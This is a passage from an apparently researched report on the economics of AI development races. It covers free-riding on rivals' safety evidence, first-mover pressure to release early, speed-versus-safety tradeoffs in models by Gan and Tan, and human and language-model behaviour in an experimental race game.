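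Keller and Rady show that accident news always produces this effect when developers can see one another's releases and respond to the current belief. In the aviation example, aircraft makers would try the new batteries earlier than a single maker would because they could learn from each other, even if they weren't competing for customers. But the effect is much weaker than free-riding. In the symmetric equilibrium, no developer releases while p is above 0.67, however many developers join the example, whereas the team limit approaches 1 as the team grows.

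The effect disappears if one success settles the question. Keller and colleagues explain that it occurs only if a pioneer's experiment makes others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments are useful to the pioneer. An oil company that strikes oil will attract others to the region, but it already knows what it wanted to know, so their drilling doesn't help it. An AI developer with a year of safe operation would benefit from more evidence from others, because its system could still fail.

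It also disappears if developers can't see who has released. Bonatti and Hörner study this case, in which accidents are public but use of the risky technology is hidden. Internal deployment of AI can be like this, since outsiders may hear about an accident without knowing how widely other companies use similar systems. If others don't know that a developer has released, its clean record can't encourage them to follow, so nobody starts above the solo limit.

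Hidden releases also make timing unpredictable. A developer would wait and learn from another if it knew the other would start soon, but would go first if it expected a long delay. No fixed pair of dates satisfies both developers, so each has to choose its date at random. For the example with three developers and p = 0.5, Bonatti and Hörner's formulas give each developer a 5 per cent chance of starting immediately and a longest possible wait of about eight years. The opportunity is worth 2.0 to each, compared with 3.0 when they can see one another's releases. Adding more developers slows learning further and makes none of them better off.

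*Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) models fully patient players, who care as much about the distant future as about today. They also receive a little free evidence from outside, so they eventually learn the truth whatever they do. They still free-ride, but they gain nothing by bringing other players' experiments forward, so the encouragement effect vanishes. This case matters little in practice for companies that want profits soon.

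### What must hold for AI developers

For free-riding to delay AI releases, the evidence from other developers' systems must be relevant, public and timely.

The example assumes that risks are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), so the evidence is perfectly relevant. If ρ were 0, a developer would gain nothing by waiting and would go back to its solo limit of 0.60. At intermediate values, a developer still has some reason to wait, but the simple formulas no longer apply.

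A single accident may also be less conclusive than the example assumes, since even a good system fails sometimes. In Keller and Rady's analysis of this case, developers may continue after an accident if they were confident enough beforehand. The symmetric equilibrium still includes full, partial and no release, and developers still release less than a team would.

Evidence must also become public for waiting to help, and the effect of secrecy depends on what is secret. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), two players see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player that keeps experimenting might have had a success, so the other stays hopeful and experiments for longer. Each player therefore has a reason to continue even after failures, to keep the other experimenting. Players always experiment more than they would if results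 were public. In equilibria without random choices, they experiment at least as much as is socially optimal, and up to twice that amount if no success arrives.

Something similar could happen in AI if developers took a rival's continued sales as a sign that its private safety data were good. Secrecy would then make developers too reckless instead of too cautious. But Renault and colleagues model hidden successes, and a company may have different motives for hiding an accident.

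A developer may withhold safety findings for fear of helping a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. A rival may speed up in response. A laboratory with a large lead has more to lose from this and withholds its warnings more often. Other developers may therefore get the least evidence from the companies whose systems are most informative. If companies had separate markets, as in the example, this reason for silence would largely disappear.

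Finally, waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence arrives soon enough. In the next table, accidents from an unsafe system become rarer and more severe, but their average yearly cost stays at 5.

| Average time between accidents | Cost of each accident | Full-release limit | Solo limit | Team limit for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20 years | 100 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
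| 200 years | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

As accidents become rarer, an accident-free record provides less information, and all the limits approach 0.20, the point at which a release breaks even in the current year. Free-riding can therefore cause long delays over faults that appear quickly, but it has little effect on decisions about rare disasters.

Short product lives weaken the motive in the same way, because a developer that waits may learn enough only after its product is obsolete. If AI systems in the first row became obsolete after about a year on average, the limits would fall to those in the second row. The limits depend on how fast accidents reveal a danger compared with how fast profits fade.

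Some harms may not alert developers to the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Such harms also prevent the learning in the example, where everyone stops after the first accident, because developers can't respond to an accident that nobody has recognised.

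*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a variant of its model with a deployment lag, in which a rival can't see a firm's internal capabilities until the lag has passed. If a developer uses a system internally for a year before releasing it, others may get their first evidence about that system when its successor is already in use.

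## Why rivalry pushes developers to release early

The developers in the last section had separate markets, so one that waited lost only time. If developers compete for the same customers, one that waits also leaves those customers to its rival. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

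### What waiting costs

Suppose two developers share a market that is worth 1 in each of two periods. Both systems will sell, but releasing in the first period carries an expected accident cost of *a*, which another period of testing would remove. Developers that release together split the market equally. A developer that releases alone in the first period has the whole market in that period and keeps a share *k* in the second, when its rival releases. The example leaves out anything a developer could learn from its rival's release.

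| This developer's choice | Its profit if the rival releases now | Its profit if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 − a | 1 + k − a |
| Wait | 1 − k | ½ |

If the rival releases now, a developer that waits gives up its half of the first period's market. It also gives up k − ½ of the second period's, because the rival keeps more than half of the customers. These losses total k, so the developer waits only if a is larger than k.

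When a = 0.7 and there is no first-mover advantage (k = 0.5), a developer would wait if its rival released. With k = 0.8, it would release regardless of what its rival did. Both developers then release and earn 0.3 each, although they would have earned 0.5 each if both had waited. Their combined profit would be highest, at 1.3, if only one released early, because a second early release brings in no new customers and adds more accident costs. The two developers are therefore too reckless by the joint-profit benchmark.

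If developers can choose any release date, each wants to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier and earlier. Economists call this preemption. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which firms adopt a new technology under this pressure. With two firms, the first adoption can come so early that the first firm does no better than the second.

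The longer the lasting share persists, the more a developer loses by waiting. If the second period were followed by four more like it, the loss from waiting would be ½ + 5(k − ½). Even with a modest k of 0.6, the developer would lose 1.0 by waiting, which is more than the accident loss of 0.7. If the advantage lasted only one period, the developer would lose 0.6 by waiting, so it would wait.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* models an extreme case, a race to AGI in which the winner takes nearly everything. A firm that waits for more certainty may find nothing left to win, though in standard investment theory great uncertainty is a reason to delay. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds that firms in such a race may deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a loss from doing so, partly because a rival's catastrophe would hit them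 anyway.

### Where a lasting advantage could come from

An early release brings in data from users. *Echo* (2026) argues that a model in daily professional use encounters unusual requests and company-specific rules that no internet text contains. Learning from them improves the model, which attracts more users and more data. However, the paper makes this argument to support its own training method, and the argument is not based on measurements of market share.

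*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that customers who adapt a model to their own work gain know-how that may not carry over to a different one. If the developer publishes its tools and settings, customers have more reason to build on its model, but they can also reuse more of their work if they switch.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) suggests that individuals who have told an assistant about themselves for years would find it hard to start again elsewhere, though a right to take that history with them would make switching easier. In a survey of 139 ChatGPT users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 72 per cent had started with ChatGPT. They gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, against 2.82 from those who had tried another assistant first. The gap may reflect loyalty to a first choice, or people who were hard to please may already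 have tried several assistants.

AI-assisted research could create a larger advantage, because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. Tan's winner pulls away from its rivals this way. But a developer can gain this advantage by using the model only internally, so the advantage is a reason to race for capability and only indirectly a reason to release early, for example if sales pay for the computing power.

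Investors may also add to the pressure to release early. A company that appears to be ahead can probably raise money on better terms and spend it on staff and computing power. But companies that are behind can get attention too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) studies how markets responded to R1 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese developers that were challenging established American companies.

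### How long leads have lasted

Usage data suggest that most early leads are short but a few are durable. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens, the units of text that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Most users of any one model soon left it. Those who stayed tended to be customers whose problem the model was the first to solve and who then built their systems around it. Models that arrived when others were already good enough won few such customers. Some users who left a model later came back.

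On this evidence, an early release is valuable if the model can do something no other model can, but much less valuable if it is only a few weeks ahead of a similar product.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models, which only their developers can run or license, processed about 80 per cent of the tokens. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90 per cent of their performance. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but also notes later evidence that users do switch. Because OpenRouter makes switching easy, many customers may instead have thought the last 10 per cent of performance was worth paying for.

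It is harder to say how often the technical lead changed hands in 2025 and 2026, because the answer depends on the test used and on whether unreleased models count. The gap between leaders and followers was sometimes small. In July 2026, the newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* judged the Chinese model Kimi to be roughly level with Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived the month before. That is one commentator's estimate, and it concerns how quickly a follower caught up, not who led.

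The evidence therefore doesn't support a single value of k. It may be close to one half for customers who can switch by changing a line of code, and well above that for companies that have built their systems around one model. Developers also act on the k they expect, which may be too high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Developers who mistakenly believed in a large first-mover advantage would release earlier, just as they would if the advantage were real.

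### Speed or safety

Besides releasing sooner, a developer can hurry by moving staff and computing power from safety to speed. Models with this choice began with *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in which each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice to get ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises their result: cutting safety can be rational for every team even when the risk of a global calamity is high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces the wider family of models back to work on patent races from the late 1970s.

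*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, examines the role of market structure. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of achieving AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe for everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, some resources shift from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom once it does.

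A simpler example with invented figures gives the same pattern. Each of N firms puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. The more it puts into speed, the higher its rate of arrival, and if it arrives first, the probability of doom equals its own s. A safe winner gains 1 and the other firms gain nothing, while doom costs every firm h. Let r be the discount rate, and R the yearly rate at which a firm would arrive if it put everything into speed. Firm i's expected payoff is

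$$U_i=\frac{s_i(1-s_i)-h\sum_j s_j^2}{r/R+\sum_j s_j}$$

The first term in the numerator represents a safe win by firm i, and the second represents doom caused by any firm. The denominator accounts for the wait until the first firm arrives.

The table sets h = 1 and r = 0.1. The industry would reach AGI in one year on average if it put all its resources into speed, and the firms share those resources equally. All firms choose the same s in equilibrium, so s is also the probability of doom once AGI arrives.

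| Number of firms | Probability of doom on arrival | Average time to AGI | Each firm's expected payoff on arrival | Probability of doom with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 0.71 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 0.17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | −0.22 | 31% |

Shifting resources to safety makes a firm wait longer for its prize. If the firm has rivals, the shift also makes one of them more likely to win, which is why the probability of doom rises so sharply from one firm to two.

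With more than three firms, each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives. A firm among five has a one-in-five chance of winning, but doom hurts it whoever wins. All five would do better if nobody raced. But if only one firm stopped racing, it would still face doom from the other four and would lose its chance of the prize. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article about the paper from the authors' school, Dziuda gives the same reason: firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

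Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the turning point the critical market size. In the example it is 2 + 1/h firms, so the worse the catastrophe, the fewer firms it takes before they race at a loss. Nobody can calculate the real number, because it depends on the size of the prize, how much harm a catastrophe would do and how much safety spending reduces the risk.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the probability of doom given arrival also reverses at the critical number of firms. They reduce that probability below the critical number and increase it above. In the example, this happens because firms' attitude to delay depends on how many are competing. When there are only one or two, they look forward to AGI, so impatience is a reason to hurry. With more resources they will get there soon anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. When there are five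 or ten, they expect AGI to hurt them, so each has some reason to slow down to postpone it. With more resources, AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does, so slowing down achieves less and firms put more into winning.

More competitors don't always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but that additional ones make everybody less reckless. The race itself may also limit how many firms compete. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, find that only the most competitive teams take part when the winner takes everything.

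### People in a race game

Researchers have also had people play a simplified race, based on a family of models in which developers choose between slow, safe work and faster, unsafe work that may end in a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes when developers in such a race make choices that are worse for the group. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the final prize is close, developers as a group do better with safe work whenever the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent, but unsafe work spreads among them whenever the risk is below about 78 per cent. If the prize is far off and the risk is low, developers may instead stick to safe work when faster innovation would be better for the group.

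Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

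Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points. Only winners risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

These payoffs give players a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent treatment, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points in the 10 per cent treatment, 27 in the 60 per cent treatment and 7 in the 90 per cent treatment. Compared with both always playing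 Safe, this leaves them worse off only in the two riskier treatments.

Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 than at 60 per cent, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They had also preregistered the hypothesis that a participant's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

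The 10 per cent treatment differed from the others by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added this treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments were no longer statistically significant.

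The paper's title comes from findings in exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their registered predictions fail. The clearest finding is that people responded to their opponent's moves. Among participants at an average position in the race who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both participants had played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When the participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Theory gives some reason to expect developers that are behind to take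 more risk. In one equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses.

The risk in the experiment was private, since a setback cost the winner its own earnings and hurt nobody else. Participants also knew the exact risk, so they had nothing to learn about it from each other and no reason to free-ride. Every participant had a rival and faced the same prize, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Measuring that would require a group that played alone or for a smaller prize.

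### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human average of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

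The human participants and the models played differently even though their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns in the sequences of moves. The human participants used all eleven, while most models used only a few. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns.

The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When a model was told to act as an executive, changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the boldest raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants' own taste for risk had made almost no difference. However, an instruction differs from a disposition, and a model's response to an instruction doesn't show how it would behave without one.

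In games with three, four and five players, adding rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano played it 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these results don't clearly show whether more firms make a race riskier.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 per cent. The seven models may have done better, but we cannot tell from their moves alone whether they were weighing the risk or reacting to the words "Safe"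 and "Unsafe".

Neither study can estimate k or show how often real companies release too early. A company's managers answer to directors, investors and courts, and they have months to change their minds and far more than £2 at stake. They also have to guess how dangerous their system is, whereas the people and models in these games could read the maximum risk in the instructions.

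## How a catastrophe that hits everyone changes the incentives

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a setback hurt only the winner. A severe AI failure could also ruin the developers that are losing the race, which seems to give everyone a reason to slow down. Whether such a failure would restrain the race depends on how much of the loss each developer takes into account and what it expects its rivals to do.

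Suppose two developers each decide whether to hurry. Hurrying is worth 2.5 to the developer that does it, but gives its system a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other system. Each developer loses h if there is a catastrophe. If the rival is careful, hurrying raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.3, so a developer hurries if 0.3h is less than 2.5. If the rival hurries too, hurrying raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.51, so a developer hurries if 0.21h is less than 2.5.

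| Loss to each developer (h) | What the developers do | What would maximise their combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.9 | Both hurry | Both hurry |
| 4.9 to 8.3 | Both hurry | Neither hurries |
| 8.3 to 11.9 | Both hurry or neither does | Neither hurries |
| Above 11.9 | Neither hurries | Neither hurries |

A large enough loss stops the race here, but it may have to be more than twice the loss at which the developers would be better off stopping together. When h is between 4.9 and 8.3, they are too reckless because each counts only its own loss. A developer that hurries while its rival is careful causes the pair a loss of 0.6h but counts only its own 0.3h.

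When h is between 8.3 and 11.9, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A developer that expects its rival to be reckless gains less by being careful, because the catastrophe may happen anyway. Expectations matter in this range only if the developer keeps its 2.5 even when the rival's system fails, as it might if it had already earned and paid out the money. If a rival's catastrophe wiped out that gain as well, hurrying would be worth only 1.75 against a reckless rival, and the developer would hold back whenever h was above 8.3, whatever its rival did.

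### Li Gan's takeoff model

The economist Li Gan measures the first effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and compares it with the contest for customers. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share x of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

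Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\sqrt{x\,K(t)}$$

where K(t) is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months. The productivity of research, φ(F), rises tenfold over the period because AI helps with the work. Because of the square root, four times as much computing power only doubles the pace. With Gan's figures, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

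$$2^{T/12}=1+1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}$$

A developer that spends half its computing power on research finishes in 18 months. One that spends a quarter takes only four months longer, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda=\left[u(F)+v(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here u(F) is the danger of using a system of that capability, and the second term is the danger of training a more capable one whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows steadily. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 per cent.

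Slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Gan defines the value of a month as the net fall in H from one more month of delay. At full speed, this value is 0.083.

Each developer maximises

$$U=e^{-\bar H}\,e^{-rT}\,(B+\Pi w)$$

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, where $\bar H$ is the average of the three developers' H. The second discounts the future at 0.25 per cent a month. B is what a developer has if it survives, whether or not it wins. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and w is the developer's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. The model has no separate h, because a catastrophe anywhere leaves every developer with nothing.

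### Why the developers race

Let M be the value of a month and N the number of developers. If one developer takes a month longer, the hazard facing everyone falls by M/N, since its system accounts for one Nth of the total. The developer loses r through discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It therefore accepts the delay only if

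$$M \;\geq\; Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A common rule delays everyone together, so nobody's odds change and the hazard falls by the full M. The developers' combined profit therefore rises with delay as long as M is above r.

With three developers and a prize worth half the industry's value, a racing developer requires a month to be worth 8.3 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference. The other 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, the risk that each developer imposes on the others through its speed and leaves out of its own calculation.

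The table shows the outcome under each combination of forces. The 37 months follows from the formula for T.

| What each developer takes into account | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only its own loss | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and everyone's loss | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
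| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third row is the most relevant to whether shared danger can restrain a race. If there were no prize for speed, developers that cared only about their own survival would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent without any agreement. In this model, fear of a shared disaster strongly restrains developers, but competition for the prize outweighs it.

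A research share of 0.06 per cent does not halt research, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share exceeds all the computing power the developer had at the start. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the lowest probability of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47 per cent.

The common rule maximises the developers' combined profit among rules that treat them alike. By that standard, the racing developers are far too reckless.

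### How much each force explains

The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest then lowers the probability from 33 to 6 per cent, which is only 39 per cent of the gap.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much total harm for any gain, including a better chance at the prize. Neither force alone brings research near 50 per cent.

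Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed probability of 25 per cent.

| Full-speed probability of catastrophe | Contest's share of the gap if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At 25 per cent, the gap is only 21 points, and on average the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of it than the contest does. When the danger is smaller, slowing down achieves less, so a weaker contest is enough to keep developers racing at the same speed.

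These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing developers use half their computing power for research. Gan sets κ at whatever value makes them choose that share, and so attributes to the contest all the speed that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. The percentages therefore don't measure how competitive the real industry is.

Halving the strength of the contest, κ, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, while doubling it raises the probability to 81 per cent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which uses a different model, likewise finds that, for most of the values tested, races are at least as dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

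### More developers, one careful developer and published findings

Each developer races harder as more join, because it takes into account a smaller share of the harm and can win the prize from more rivals. With two developers, they spend 11 per cent of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, they spend 95 per cent, the most they can, and the probability is 81 per cent. These figures assume that total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, up to five developers.

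One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

In this model, the two rivals slow down because each is now more likely to win and has less to gain from a further lead. A safer world does not itself slow them down, because a rival's hazard lowers the value of the prize and of survival in the same proportion and so doesn't affect a developer's own choice. If the prize were smaller, the two rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

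More safety research doesn't remove the pressure either. If every developer spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to lower risk without slowing the race.

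Publishing all capability findings at once has a much larger effect. Everyone then works from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because a developer that does less research delays everyone slightly and makes everyone slightly safer, in the same proportion as a common rule would. Without any such rule, total research falls to the level the rule would produce.

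This result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. If developers published late or kept some research private, they would have a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without sharing their own.

### Which figures are assumed

The calibration is an illustrative scenario, and Gan estimates none of its main inputs from data. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three developers come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a regulatory proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The target that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40 per cent comes from the same example. Gan assumes the 5 per cent for safety, the growth of computing power, the size of the prize and the timing of the danger.

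The 40 per cent target most affects whether delay is worthwhile, because it determines how quickly safety research produces benefits. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

If the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose to use half their computing power for research. The same danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is worth less. With a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals used half would do better either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as it could. If κ keeps its original value, all three developers race at the maximum speed.

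The calibration also fails if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent. Discounting and the hazard externality alone then push developers beyond 50 per cent research, which leaves nothing to attribute to the contest. A probability that low is plausible, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, though these estimates are not specifically for a takeoff at full speed.

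Finally, each developer chooses its research share once and can't respond to what the others do. It also earns nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so the model leaves out any pressure to release products for immediate revenue.

### Tan's suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion, that players race however large the shared disaster is. Two players can deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I and takes a share k of that value, while the other gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, each loses h. Their expected payoffs are

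$$\text{First: } k(1-p)V-ph-I \qquad\qquad \text{Second: } (1-k)(1-p)V-ph$$

The term ph appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{(2k-1)(1-p)}$$

and this threshold doesn't depend on h. But the first player can expect a profit only if

$$V>\frac{I+ph}{k(1-p)}$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger h widens this region.

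For example, suppose p = 0.2, I = 10, and the winner takes everything. A player deploys once V exceeds 12.5, but it can expect a profit only if V exceeds 37.5 when h is 100, or 262.5 when h is 1,000.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the winner taking nearly everything, although Tan stresses that point. If the loser keeps a quarter of the market, the three figures become 25, 50 and 350, and the suicide region remains. It also remains even though the catastrophe ruins the winner too, because the first player's payoff already includes that loss. A loss that fell only on the player that deployed, like the liability in Choi and colleagues' model, would not cancel.

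The result comes from using the same p in both payoffs. This amounts to assuming that when one player waits, its rival deploys at that moment with an equally dangerous system. Waiting then gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

Suppose instead that the rival might also wait. Let V = 60 and k = 0.75, with p and I as before. Deploying first is worth 26 − 0.2h. Waiting is worth 12 − 0.2h if the rival deploys. If both wait until the system is safe and then share the market, each earns 20, ignoring any loss from the delay.

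| Chance that the rival deploys if this player waits | Shared loss (h) above which the player waits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 660 |
| 100% | Never |

A large enough disaster restrains a player unless that player is certain its rival will deploy. When h is above 30, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and so is a race in which each player expects the other to deploy immediately. Tan explains how players could be trapped in that race but doesn't show that they must be.

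Tan acknowledges part of this, writing that a player would go back to weighing the full expected loss if reliable monitoring showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), published by RAND, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas once it is under way the opponent accelerates by default. This is an assumption about how rivals behave, though it may describe some of them well. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can watch and respond to each other, a high enough risk of shared disaster rules out perpetual racing, as a later section explains.

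The comparison also covers only a single moment. In Tan's model, p falls as players spend longer on safety research, but he doesn't work out the best time to deploy, which he leaves for future work. The thresholds therefore omit much of what a player would gain by waiting.

A larger shared disaster can even speed up a race if players disagree about whose system is safer. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. If it expects the rival to deploy first unless it does, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by 0.1h, where h is its loss from a catastrophe. A worse disaster therefore makes it more eager to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If two players each believe their own system is safer, at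 least one of them is wrong.

Tan and Gan reach different conclusions partly because Tan assumes that only the first system deployed can cause a catastrophe, while Gan assumes that every developer's system adds to the hazard. In Gan's model, restraint therefore always reduces the hazard.

If both systems reach the market, the risk added by the second depends on how correlated their risks are. Suppose each system has a probability p of 0.2 of being unsafe and the rival releases regardless. A second release raises the probability that at least one system is unsafe by 16 percentage points if the risks are independent, by about 3 if their correlation ρ is 0.8, and not at all if ρ is 1. A developer whose system shares all its rival's flaws can therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe by holding back alone.

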